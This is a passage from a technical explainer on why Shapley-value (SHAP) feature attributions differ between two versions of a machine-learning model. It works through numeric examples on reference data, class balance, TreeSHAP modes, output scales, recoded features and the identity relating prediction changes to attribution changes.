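A hiring example from Merrick and Taly can illustrate the opposite case. A moving company's model returns 1 for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. Among the applicants, 90% are men and half are good lifters, all of them men. For a male applicant who lifts well, marginal Shapley values give

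1 = 0.5 + 0.05 (being male) + 0.45 (lifting).

The model treats the two features symmetrically, but being male receives little credit because it hardly distinguishes this applicant from the others. Now suppose that the company retrains the model and obtains exactly the same function, but takes its new reference from a pool in which all four combinations are equally common. The explanation becomes

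1 = 0.25 + 0.375 (being male) + 0.375 (lifting).

The attribution for being male is now more than seven times as large. An auditor might suspect that the new version discriminates more, though only the pool of applicants has changed.

Usually, the model and the reference change together, and then the size of each part depends on the order in which one changes them. Consider a linear model with one feature, no intercept and x = 2. Its weight rises from 2 to 3, and the reference mean rises from 0 to 1. Each cell of the table gives the baseline term plus the attribution, which equal the prediction:

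| | Old reference, mean 0 | New reference, mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, weight 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Version B, weight 3 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The attribution falls from 4 to 3. Changing the model first raises the attribution from 4 to 6, and changing the reference then lowers it to 3, so the model part is +2 and the reference part is −3. Changing the reference first lowers the attribution from 4 to 2, and changing the model then raises it to 3, so the model part is +1 and the reference part is −2.

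The baseline term rises by 3. If the model is changed first, the model part is 0 and the reference part is +3. If the reference is changed first, the model part is +1 and the reference part is +2. In either order, the reference part of the baseline term cancels the reference part of the attribution. This follows from local accuracy, because the prediction does not depend on the reference.

The results of the two orders differ by the change in weight times the change in the reference mean, here 1 × 1. Neither order is more correct. Averaging them gives a model part of +1.5 and a reference part of −2.5 for the attribution. This is the Shapley formula again, with the model and the reference as the two players. Changing the model first has the practical advantage of showing what the explanation would have been if the developers had replaced only the model. An audit that uses one reference for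 both versions has no reference part, but its model part still depends on which reference it uses.

The difference function, f_B − f_A, makes this dependence easier to understand. Marginal Shapley values are linear in the model, so the model part of an attribution change is the attribution of the difference function. In the example, the difference function is 3x − 2x = x. Its attribution at x = 2 is 2 against a mean of 0 and 1 against a mean of 1, which are the two model parts found above. For the baseline term, the model part is the average of the difference function over the reference, so the split of Δφ_0 does not depend on the order if the difference function has the same average on both references.

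With the conditional value function, changing the reference can change the attributions without moving the baseline term. For example, when the reference shrank to two points, model A's conditional attributions at (1, 1) went from 2 and 1 to 1.5 each, while the baseline term stayed at 1. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) describes conditional values as explaining the model combined with the dependencies in the data. A change in those dependencies alone can therefore change the explanation.

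Sundararajan and Najmi found an extreme form of this sensitivity. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features and computed conditional attributions directly from the training data. When they added tiny amounts of noise to the data, all ten features received identical attributions. The noise made every value unique, so any single feature identified the patient, and the first feature in each ordering received the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Treating nearby values as equal could reduce the problem, but the attributions then depended on how close values had to be to count as equal.

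### A change in class balance

Retraining can also move the baseline term and leave every attribution alone. This happens in logistic regression when developers add positive cases to the training data, as they often do when positives such as frauds are rare. Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of a positive outcome at x into two terms:

log-odds(x) = ln(n_1 / n_0) + ln[ p(x | positive) / p(x | negative) ],

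where n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of positive and negative training cases and p is the density of the features within each class. Suppose that version B's training data contain twice as many positives from the same source. The densities stay the same, and n_1 doubles. The log-odds therefore rise by ln 2, about 0.69, at every x.

Logistic regression fits the log-odds with a linear function b + Σ β_i x_i. If the true log-odds are linear, the new fit has an intercept about ln 2 higher and the same slopes, apart from sampling error. The marginal attributions on the log-odds scale, β_i(x_i − μ_i), do not contain the intercept, so with an unchanged reference they stay the same and the whole change is in φ_0. The predictions can still look very different. An applicant with a predicted default probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) under version A has a predicted probability of 33% (odds of 1 to 2)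 under version B.

The slopes are less stable if the true log-odds are curved, because the best linear fit then depends on where most of the training cases lie. A penalty on large coefficients can also shift the slopes, because its strength relative to the data changes with the number of cases.

The result also assumes that the reference stays the same, but it changes if each version uses its own training data. Suppose the model has one feature, normally distributed with variance 2 in both classes and a mean of 2 among positives and 0 among negatives. The log-odds are then linear in the feature with a slope of 1. If the old data contain 100 positives and 300 negatives, the feature's overall mean is 0.5. Increasing the positives to 200 raises the mean to 0.8, so every attribution for this feature falls by 0.3 and the baseline term rises by 0.69 + 0.3 = 0.99. The model part of Δφ_0 is 0.69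 and the reference part is 0.3. These parts are the same whether the model or the reference is changed first, because the difference function is a constant, ln 2.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP: a reference inside the model

In the examples so far, the user supplies the reference. The original version of TreeSHAP, now called path-dependent, does not require this. It weights branches by the training-sample counts stored in each tree, so the background dataset is optional in this mode, according to SHAP's current documentation.

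The counts thus serve as the reference, and the baseline term is the average output over the training samples. A retrained model contains new counts, so it brings its own reference. Suppose that a tree computes "x1 and x2", which means that it returns 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. It splits on x1 first and then, in the branch where x1 = 1, on x2. In the training data, (1, 1) and (0, 0) each have a frequency of 0.4, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a frequency of 0.1. A second tree computes the same function from the same data but splits on x2 first. For the input (1, 1), the algorithm gives these values of v:

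| Known features | Tree that splits on x1 first | Tree that splits on x2 first |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

In the tree that splits on x1 first, the algorithm follows the branch for x1 = 1 if only x1 is known. Half the training samples reached this branch, and 0.4/0.5 = 80% of them have x2 = 1, so v is 0.8. If only x2 is known, the algorithm gives each branch of the first split a weight of 0.5 because x1 is unknown. The branch for x1 = 0 returns 0, and the branch for x1 = 1 returns 1 because x2 = 1, so the weighted average is 0.5.

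The Shapley formula then gives

φ_1 = ½(0.8 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.45,

φ_2 = ½(0.5 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.15.

For the tree that splits on x2 first, the attributions are 0.15 for x1 and 0.45 for x2. Both trees have a baseline term of 0.4 and an output of 1, and in each tree the baseline term and attributions sum exactly to the output. If the trees were versions A and B, x1's attribution would fall by two thirds while the prediction and baseline term stayed the same.

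In both trees, the marginal and conditional Shapley values are 0.3 for each feature. The path-dependent algorithm gives neither set of values because it mixes the two value functions. It sets v to the conditional value, 0.8, when only the first split's feature is known, and to the marginal value, 0.5, when only the other feature is known. Sundararajan and Najmi report that when they asked Scott Lundberg which feature distribution the method assumes, he answered, "the distribution generated by the tree".

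Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that the problem does not go away with more data. In their example, two regression trees compute the same function of two features but begin with different splits. For one region of the input space, which contains 27% of the data, their parameters give these attributions:

| Method | Tree that splits on x2 first | Tree that splits on x1 first |
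|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | −0.490 and −0.250 | −0.287 and −0.453 |
| Marginal Shapley values | −0.395 and −0.345 | −0.395 and −0.345 |

The path-dependent values rank the two features in opposite orders between the two trees. Filom and colleagues chose the parameters so that the two possible first splits reduce the error by almost the same amount. A slightly different training sample, such as new data used for retraining, could therefore easily change which tree the training algorithm picks.

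Path-dependent attributions can also change when the tree does not. Suppose version B keeps the tree that splits on x1 first, but the four combinations are equally common in its training data. The baseline term falls from 0.4 to 0.25, and the attributions at (1, 1) go from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.375 each. This is a pure reference effect, because the function and the prediction are unchanged, but path-dependent TreeSHAP offers no direct way to identify it. To compute the mixed term φ_i(B, old), one would have to run the old data through version B's trees and replace the stored counts.

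Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal values from a user-supplied background dataset. For a given dataset, its results depend only on the function the trees compute, and both model versions can use the same dataset. Running time is proportional to the dataset's size, while the variance of the sampling error is inversely proportional to it. According to Filom and colleagues, SHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 background samples.

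Users can easily switch between the two modes by accident. In an older edition of the SHAP documentation, the default was interventional if the user passed background data and path-dependent otherwise. Someone who explained version A with a background dataset and version B without one would therefore have compared two different value functions. The current default is "auto".

For models made of symmetric trees, such as those the CatBoost library builds, Filom and colleagues avoid the computation that a large background dataset requires. In a symmetric tree, all splits at the same depth use the same feature and threshold, and the training counts stored in the leaves are enough to calculate marginal Shapley values over the entire training set. The explanations no longer depend on the order of the splits. But the reference is still the model's own training data, so retraining on new data replaces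 the reference here too.

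## Are both versions explained on the same output scale and the same features?

Even if both versions use the same reference, their explanations may describe different outputs or divide an output among different features. Under local accuracy, the baseline-adjusted prediction change, Δf(x) − Δφ_0, equals the sum of the attribution changes only if f is the quantity the method explained and is the same quantity in both versions.

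### Probabilities, log-odds and decisions

A binary classifier's output can be a probability p or the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds rise with probability, but not at a constant rate. A move from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while a move from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65. The second move is smaller in probability but about eight times as large in log-odds, so probability changes can't be meaningfully compared with log-odds attributions.

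SHAP's default settings make it easy to compare attributions on different scales by mistake. Its explainer for tree models explains the raw output of the trees, which is a probability for each class in scikit-learn's random forest classifier but log-odds in XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers. If version A is a random forest and version B is an XGBoost model, the same line of code therefore returns attributions in different units. A sum check won't reveal the mismatch, because each set adds up correctly on its own scale.

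The scale also affects whether an explanation changes at all. Suppose a fraud model has one feature and a single reference input, and version B doubles the odds everywhere, as in the earlier example of added positive cases.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds at the reference input | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Odds for the explained case | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Log-odds: baseline term + attribution | 0 + 1.39 | 0.69 + 1.39 |
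| Probability: baseline term + attribution | 0.50 + 0.30 | 0.67 + 0.22 |

The change can be described correctly on either scale. In log-odds, only the baseline term changes, as before. In probability, the attribution falls by about a quarter even though the prediction rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

With several features, explaining the probability requires a separate calculation from explaining the log-odds, because applying the logistic function to each log-odds attribution would give values that don't add up to the probability. The two explanations can differ in the signs of the attributions and the ranking of features, as well as in size. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases for a logistic model with two independent, normally distributed features. When the average log-odds was 1 and the feature contributions had standard deviations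 of 2 and 1, the two scales gave different signs in 10.7% of cases and a different most important feature in 5.5%.

The sign can differ because the logistic curve flattens towards the top. A feature at its average value has a log-odds attribution of zero, but learning that value reduces uncertainty about the log-odds. When the average log-odds is positive, less uncertainty means a higher expected probability, so the feature gets a positive attribution on the probability scale. When Kumar and Chandran made both standard deviations 100 times smaller, the disagreements fell to 0.23% and 0.11%, because the curve is almost straight over a short range.

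A yes-or-no decision is a third possible output. Its attributions jump at the threshold, so a tiny change in the log-odds between versions can change the whole explanation. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the organization uses, which is the decision when it accepts or rejects loans and the probability when it estimates default rates.

### Scores for more than two classes

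A neural network with several classes usually computes a score f_c(x), called a logit, for each class c. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

Adding the same function h(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(h(x)), which cancels. All the probabilities stay the same at every input. The attributions do not, because of the linearity of Shapley values, which Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, state as

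φ_i(αf + βg) = αφ_i(f) + βφ_i(g).

When α and β are both 1, each class's explanation gains the attributions of h, and its baseline term gains the average of h over the reference.

In the following example, the reference averages of x1 and x2 are 0 and the explained input is (1, 1). Version B adds h(x) = −4·x1 to both scores.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "cat" | 2·x1 + x2 | −2·x1 + x2 |
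| Score for "dog" | x1 − x2 | −3·x1 − x2 |
| Probability of "cat" | 95% | 95% |
| Attributions for the "cat" score | 2 and 1 | −2 and 1 |
| Attributions for "cat" minus "dog" | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

If we look only at the "cat" score, x1 changes from the strongest evidence for a cat to evidence against one, even though the two versions give the same probabilities for every input.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this argument for the gradients of class scores and concluded that a score's gradient is meaningless on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in an image classifier altered to add the same amount, which depended on one corner of the network's last pooling layer, to every score. Heatmaps for the scores became strongly distorted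 and tended to look the same for every class, while those for the probabilities did not change.

That network was altered on purpose, so the experiment cannot show how large h usually is after ordinary retraining. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and is the same for every h, so each training run could end with a different h.

Explaining the difference between two class scores avoids the problem. Subtracting the scores cancels h and leaves f_c − f_k = ln(p_c / p_k), which depends only on the probabilities. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proposes the same remedy for image heatmaps, so that they explain why the model favours one class over a competitor. An early DeepLIFT paper, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), instead takes each weight leading to a class score and subtracts the average of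 the corresponding weights for all classes. A binary model with one score needs no correction, since its log-odds already compare the two classes.

With D classes, D − 1 independent log-ratios describe the whole prediction. Noé and colleagues explain them together by giving each feature a vector instead of a single number. For one iris that their model classified as *versicolor*, petal length contributed strongly to the prediction but had almost no effect on the weight of *virginica*. Any contrast must involve the same classes in both model versions, which is why Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, score version B's predicted class in both versions.

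### Temperature scaling

Developers often correct an overconfident classifier after training by dividing all its scores by a constant T, the temperature. This divides each score's baseline term and attributions by T as well, by linearity. The predicted label stays the same because dividing by a positive number does not change which score is highest.

With T = 2, the probability of "cat" in version A falls from 95% to 82%, and the attributions for its score fall from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0.5. The order of the two features and their shares of the total do not change, but an auditor who looked only at magnitudes might think the new version relies half as much on both. Taking differences between scores does not remove this effect, because the differences shrink by the same factor.

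On the probability scale, the two versions' attributions generally don't differ by a common factor, and the order of the features can change. Decisions that depend on a threshold can also change. For example, a rule that accepts only predictions above 90% would accept the old version's "cat" prediction and reject the new version's.

### Added and dropped features

If version B has a feature that version A lacks, the two explanations have different lengths. One can fix this by extending A to a function that takes the new feature as an input but never uses it. Under the marginal value function, the new feature's attribution in A is then zero, because changing its value in a hybrid input does not change A's output. The other attributions stay the same, so one can add a zero to the old explanation.

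The conditional value function can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, as in the earlier example f(x1, x2) = x1, where the two features always agreed. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers the same model when the features agree only with probability p. At (1, 1), learning x2 alone changes the expected output from 1/2 to p, so x2 receives (p − 1/2)/2. For p = 0.9, x2 receives 0.20 and x1 receives 0.30.

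Let this model be version A, and let version B be the average of the two features, (x1 + x2)/2. Both versions output 1 at (1, 1) and have a baseline term of 0.5.

| Value function | x1 in A | x1 in B | x2 in A | x2 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The marginal form shows the full shift from x1 to x2. In the conditional form, the new feature's attribution rises by only 0.05, because it already had credit in the earlier model, which did not use it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that this does not violate the Shapley axioms, since the axioms apply to the value function v(S) and not directly to the model.

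For a dropped feature, one extends version B in the same way. The conditional form can be useful here. Suppose a lender removes race from its model but keeps the applicant's neighbourhood. The marginal attribution of race becomes zero by construction, while the conditional attribution can remain large if neighbourhood predicts race. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the argument that crediting features without a direct effect can help diagnose the use of an undesirable proxy, as in redlining.

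### Recoded features

A new version may also keep a feature but represent it differently, for example by replacing exact ages with age groups. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that this can change SHAP explanations considerably. For one person in US census data, grouping age into 12 equal intervals dropped age from the most important feature to the fifth most important, even though the classifier stayed the same. In another experiment, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to almost zero.

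They also retrained the model for each grouping, and age then moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. The dataset has only eight features, so the ranking must count the columns for a single feature's categories separately. Rankings are hard to compare when one version uses this coding, called one-hot, and the other does not. Hwang and colleagues add up the attributions of a feature's columns to estimate its total effect. If the model contains interactions, this sum can differ from the Shapley value of the feature treated as a single player.

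In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran a more controlled comparison of SHAP and LIME. He trained a random forest on the UCI Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then froze it. A function q replaced each age with the midpoint of its group before the forest received it. Patel used three, five or ten groups, either equally wide or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three equally wide groups, every age below 41.3 was replaced with 29.2. He explained the same 120 test cases in every condition, using 40 reference cases for Kernel SHAP. The model encoded categories internally, so occupation had one attribution instead of 15.

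Freezing the forest does not freeze the function that SHAP explains. If R is the reference and f∘q means "first regroup age, then apply the forest", Patel shows that

φ(f∘q; x, R) = φ(f; q(x), q(R)).

The two sides are equal because q acts on one feature, so regrouping the age in a hybrid input gives the same result as building the hybrid from regrouped inputs. The explained case and the reference have therefore both changed. Equivalently, f∘q and f are different functions of exact age, and the changes in attribution equal the attributions of f∘q − f.

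If version B uses regrouped ages, one can explain it on those groups or treat the regrouping as part of the model and explain it on exact ages. Both approaches give the same marginal Shapley values, provided that the reference contains the same people. LIME explanations may differ, because LIME fits them to perturbed inputs in the original coding.

Patel compared each change in the attribution for age with a noise floor, the amount by which attributions differ when the same explainer runs again on the same model and input. For SHAP, the noise floor was typically 0.00036 in probability. The table gives medians, except in the last column.

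| Age groups | Change in SHAP attribution | SHAP change ÷ noise floor | LIME change ÷ noise floor | Change in predicted probability | Cases with a new predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59.4 | 3.2 | 0.0052 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17.0 | 1.2 | 0.0034 | 1.7% |
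| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.0014 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.8% |

SHAP's changes exceeded the noise in all six conditions. Depending on the grouping, between 45% and 94% of cases kept their predicted class but had a change in age's attribution larger than 95% of the noise measurements. SHAP's noise was so small, though, that even small changes could exceed this threshold. With ten groups, the typical change was only about a tenth of a percentage point. The order of the features also hardly changed. The median rank correlation never fell below 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

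LIME's changes clearly exceeded its noise only with three equally wide groups. The other groupings may still have affected LIME. Patel used the same random draws before and after regrouping but different draws to measure the noise, so a ratio of change to noise below 1 means only that the effect of regrouping is smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs.

Local accuracy may explain part of the contrast between the methods, because SHAP must distribute any baseline-adjusted prediction change among the features, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. Consistent with this, the rank correlation between the size of the change in age's attribution and the size of the prediction change was 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP and about 0.10 for LIME. Patel could not rule out other explanations, such as LIME's greater noise, and he tested only one feature, one dataset and one type of model.

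He also trained a second forest on regrouped ages, which is closer to what happens when developers replace a model. Across 60 cases, age's share of total absolute attribution typically changed by 0.020 under SHAP, about twice as much as with the frozen forest and five groups of equal numbers. Because both the trees and the coding changed, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

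## What does a change in the prediction prove about the attributions?

A change in the prediction alone proves nothing about the attributions, because the baseline term may have changed by the same amount. If the change in the baseline term is also known, subtracting it from the change in the prediction gives the sum of the attribution changes. The attributions must have changed by at least the size of that sum in total, but they could have changed by any larger amount.

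### The change identity

Suppose that versions A and B return the same kind of output, use the same M features and have explanations that satisfy local accuracy. For the input x, this gives one equation per version:

f_A(x) = φ_0(A) + Σ φ_i(A),

f_B(x) = φ_0(B) + Σ φ_i(B).

Subtracting the first equation from the second and pairing the terms feature by feature gives

f_B(x) − f_A(x) = [φ_0(B) − φ_0(A)] + Σ [φ_i(B) − φ_i(A)],

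or, in shorter notation, Δf(x) = Δφ_0 + Σ Δφ_i. Moving the baseline term to the left-hand side leaves the attribution changes by themselves:

Δf(x) − Δφ_0 = Σ Δφ_i.

The left-hand side is the baseline-adjusted prediction change, which can be calculated from only two predictions and two baseline terms. The identity holds for every exact method, however the method divides the total among the features. In the two disease-risk trees of Lundberg and colleagues, for example, the prediction for a patient with fever and cough rises from 80 to 90, and the baseline term rises from 20 to 25. The attributions must therefore rise by 5 in total. The SHAP value for fever stays the same and the value for cough rises by 5, while the Saabas value for fever rises by 20 and the value for cough falls by 15.

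The attributions can change by more than the prediction does. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) uses Shapley values to explain FinBERT, a language model that scores the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A statement about stable earnings scored 0.61 when it concerned Amazon and 0.91 when it concerned Coca-Cola. We can treat the model with each company name fixed as a separate version that takes the remaining words as input. The attribution of "stable" rose from 0.38 with Amazon to 0.52 with Coca-Cola, and that of "earnings" rose from 0.36 to 0.61. Together they rose by 0.39, while the score rose by only 0.30. Local accuracy implies that the baseline term fell by 0.09, from −0.13 to −0.22.

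For an approximate method, the identity has one more term. If e is the gap between a prediction and the sum of its explanation, then Δf(x) = Δφ_0 + Σ Δφ_i + Δe. If the gap is the same in both versions, Δe is zero. Hemmat and Fatemi's conservation error compares Σ Δφ_i with Δf(x) and leaves out Δφ_0, so it can be large even when both explanations add up exactly to their predictions.

### How much must the attributions change?

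Attribution changes of opposite sign cancel in the sum Σ Δφ_i, but their absolute values do not. The absolute changes therefore total at least as much as the baseline-adjusted prediction change:

Σ |Δφ_i| ≥ |Δf(x) − Δφ_0|.

The two sides are equal when no two attributions move in opposite directions.

The M attribution changes have an average of (Δf(x) − Δφ_0)/M, so at least one attribution must change by |Δf(x) − Δφ_0|/M or more, in the same direction as their sum.

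Suppose an applicant's predicted probability of default rises from 0.28 to 0.34, while the baseline term falls from 0.14 to 0.10. The adjusted change is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. If the model has five features, at least one attribution has risen by 0.02 or more. If it has 100 features, the guaranteed rise is only 0.001, and two runs of a sampling method on the same model could easily differ by that much. The total absolute change in the attributions is at least 0.10 in both cases, so this bound is more useful than the first for models with many features.

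### Five replacements of one model

The table illustrates the possible combinations, starting from version A in the first section, 1 + 2·x1 + x2. Each numbered row replaces A with a different version B. As before, the explained input is (1, 1) and the reference inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

| Model | Prediction | Baseline term | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | Δf − Δφ_0 | Total absolute change in attributions |
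|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: 1 + 2·x1 + x2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | | |
| (1) 1 + x1 + 2·x2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2) 2 + 2·x1 + x2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (3) 3·x1 + x2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| (4) f_A + x1·x2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1 | 1 |
| (5) f_A + (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

For the linear versions, the attributions are β_i(x_i − μ_i), where both reference averages μ_i are zero. For the last two versions, linearity lets us explain the added term separately and add the result to A's explanation.

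In replacement (4), the added term x1·x2 averages 0 over the reference. It still averages 0 when only one feature is known, because the other is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The term rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature becomes known, whichever feature that is, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

In replacement (5), the added term is 4 at (−1, −1) and 0 at the other three reference inputs, so it averages 1. Knowing that either feature equals 1 makes one factor, and therefore the whole term, zero. The first feature to become known therefore lowers the average from 1 to 0, and the second doesn't change it. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature −½.

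The change in the prediction alone gives the wrong answer about the attributions for four of these five replacements. The prediction changes in (2), where the attributions stay the same, and it stays at 4 in (1), (3) and (5), where they change. The baseline-adjusted change is nonzero in (3), (4) and (5), which shows that the attributions changed. It is zero in (2), where no attribution has to change and none does. It is also zero in (1), although the attributions change, because the attribution of x1 falls by exactly as much as that of x2 rises.

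Replacement (3) is the clearest case of the explanation changing while the prediction stays the same. The prediction remains 4 but the baseline term falls by 1, so the attributions must rise by 1 in total. In replacement (2), the prediction changes but the attributions don't, as in the earlier example of a logistic regression retrained with twice as many positive cases.

### A change relative to the average change

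If both versions use the same marginal reference, the baseline-adjusted change has a simple meaning. Let d = f_B − f_A be the difference function. At the explained input, Δf(x) is d(x). Each baseline term is an average output over the same reference inputs, so Δφ_0 is the average of d over those inputs. Therefore

Σ Δφ_i = d(x) − (average of d over the reference).

The sum of the attributions rises if the new version raises the output for this case by more than it raises the average output over the reference cases. The next table gives d at each of the four reference inputs, the first of which is also the explained input.

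| Replacement | d at (1, 1) | d at (1, −1) | d at (−1, 1) | d at (−1, −1) | Average of d | d at (1, 1) minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (3) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| (4) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In replacement (5), the two versions disagree at only one of the four reference inputs, (−1, −1). This difference raises the average prediction by 1 and lowers the sum of the attributions at the explained input, (1, 1), by 1. A person's explanation can therefore change because the model's predictions for other people have changed. If a new credit model raises applicants' average risk score by 0.05 but leaves one applicant's score unchanged, that applicant's attributions fall by 0.05 in total.

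The differences between the predictions and their average must average zero over the reference set. A new version that raises the sum of the attributions for some reference cases must therefore lower it for others.

If each version has its own reference, the change identity still holds, but Δφ_0 then includes the effect of the change in reference, so the adjusted change no longer has this simple meaning.

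### Why there is no maximum

The baseline-adjusted change is the sum of the changes in the attributions, so arbitrarily large changes can cancel. For example, suppose a new version adds k·(x1 − x2) to f_A, where k is any number. The added term is zero at (1, 1) and averages zero over the reference, so the prediction remains 4 and the baseline term remains 1. The attributions become 2 + k and 1 − k. Setting k = −1 gives replacement (1). Setting k = 100 gives attributions of 102 and −99, a total absolute change of 200.

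Comparing the versions' predictions at x and their baseline terms does not reveal this, but comparing their outputs at other inputs would. At (1, −1), version A returns 2, and the version with k = 100 returns 202. To put an upper bound on the attribution changes, we therefore need to know something about how far the two versions differ at inputs other than x.

With two features, it is possible to write down exactly what the prediction determines and what it leaves open. Chen and Guo write out the Shapley formula for two features and a single reference input. In terms of the value function, and with the terms rearranged, it becomes

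φ_1 = ½[f(x) − φ_0] + ½[v({1}) − v({2})],

φ_2 = ½[f(x) − φ_0] − ½[v({1}) − v({2})],

where v({1}) is the output when only feature 1 is known. Taking the difference between versions gives

Δφ_1 = ½[Δf(x) − Δφ_0] + ½[Δv({1}) − Δv({2})],

and the same expression with a minus sign in the middle for Δφ_2. Both features share the first term, which the predictions and baseline terms determine. The second term moves credit from one feature to the other. It depends on the model's outputs for hybrid inputs, about which the prediction at x says nothing.

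The second term can be much larger than the first, as another example from Chen and Guo illustrates. They used BART-Large-MNLI, a language model from Meta, to assign a description of the lending company Upstart to an industry. The reference was the same sentence without the words "AI" and "lending". The model gave these probabilities:

| Words present | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
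| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

These are two outputs of one model, but the identity applies to any two functions with the same inputs, so we can treat the technology output as version A and the finance output as version B. The prediction falls by 0.23 and the baseline term by 0.08, which leaves an adjusted change of −0.15. Yet the attribution of "AI" falls from 0.55 to −0.31, while the attribution of "lending" rises from −0.22 to 0.48. The absolute changes total about 1.56, which is about ten times the guaranteed minimum of 0.15.

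We also can't tell from the identity which attribution changed. We can sometimes tell by using Lundberg and Lee's consistency property or a similar rule by Chen and Guo, but only if the feature's effect is at least as large in one model as in the other for every combination of the other features.

In the Upstart example, adding "AI" raises the probability of technology by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it. It lowers the probability of finance by 0.13 and 0.49 in the same two cases. The attribution of "AI" must therefore be larger for technology than for finance, but this conclusion requires all four rows of the table. Chen and Guo also tried to extend the rule to different features in different models, such as gross margin for Amazon and earnings for Tesla, and concluded that such comparisons are not valid in general.

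Large attribution changes that cancel out matter to people who want to change a decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares explanations from different kinds of models, such as linear models and tree ensembles, and argues that two such models can classify a person identically and still imply different routes to a better outcome. However, models that assign the same class can still predict different scores, so some of the disagreement between their explanations may come from that difference.

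### One model at two inputs

A proposition from research on model monitoring seems to contradict replacement (2). Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, state that if a model's predictions for two inputs x and x' differ, the explanations differ as well. Their proof uses efficiency, the game-theoretic name for local accuracy. The same model explains both inputs against the same reference, so the baseline term is the same:

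Σ φ_i(x) = f(x) − φ_0,

Σ φ_i(x') = f(x') − φ_0.

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels φ_0 and leaves

Σ [φ_i(x') − φ_i(x)] = f(x') − f(x).

If the right-hand side is not zero, at least one term on the left must also be nonzero. Mougan Navarro (2025) states in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that the two explanations must therefore differ in at least one component.

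If two model versions give different predictions for the same input, then at least one attribution or the baseline term differs. The attributions can all stay the same because the baseline terms need not cancel. In Replacement (2), for example, the predictions are 4 and 5, but both explanations attribute 2 to x1 and 1 to x2. To conclude that an attribution differs, one has to know that Δf(x) ≠ Δφ_0.

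Even for a single model, the proposition needs a fixed reference. If the model is f(x) = x, explaining x = 1 against a reference average of 0 and x = 2 against a reference average of 1 gives an attribution of 1 both times, although the predictions are 1 and 2. Software that recomputes the reference from each new batch of data can therefore break the guarantee. In an earlier version of the paper, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) explained tree models with path-dependent TreeSHAP. This method preserves the guarantee when the model stays the same, because it uses the training counts in the model's trees as the reference for both inputs.

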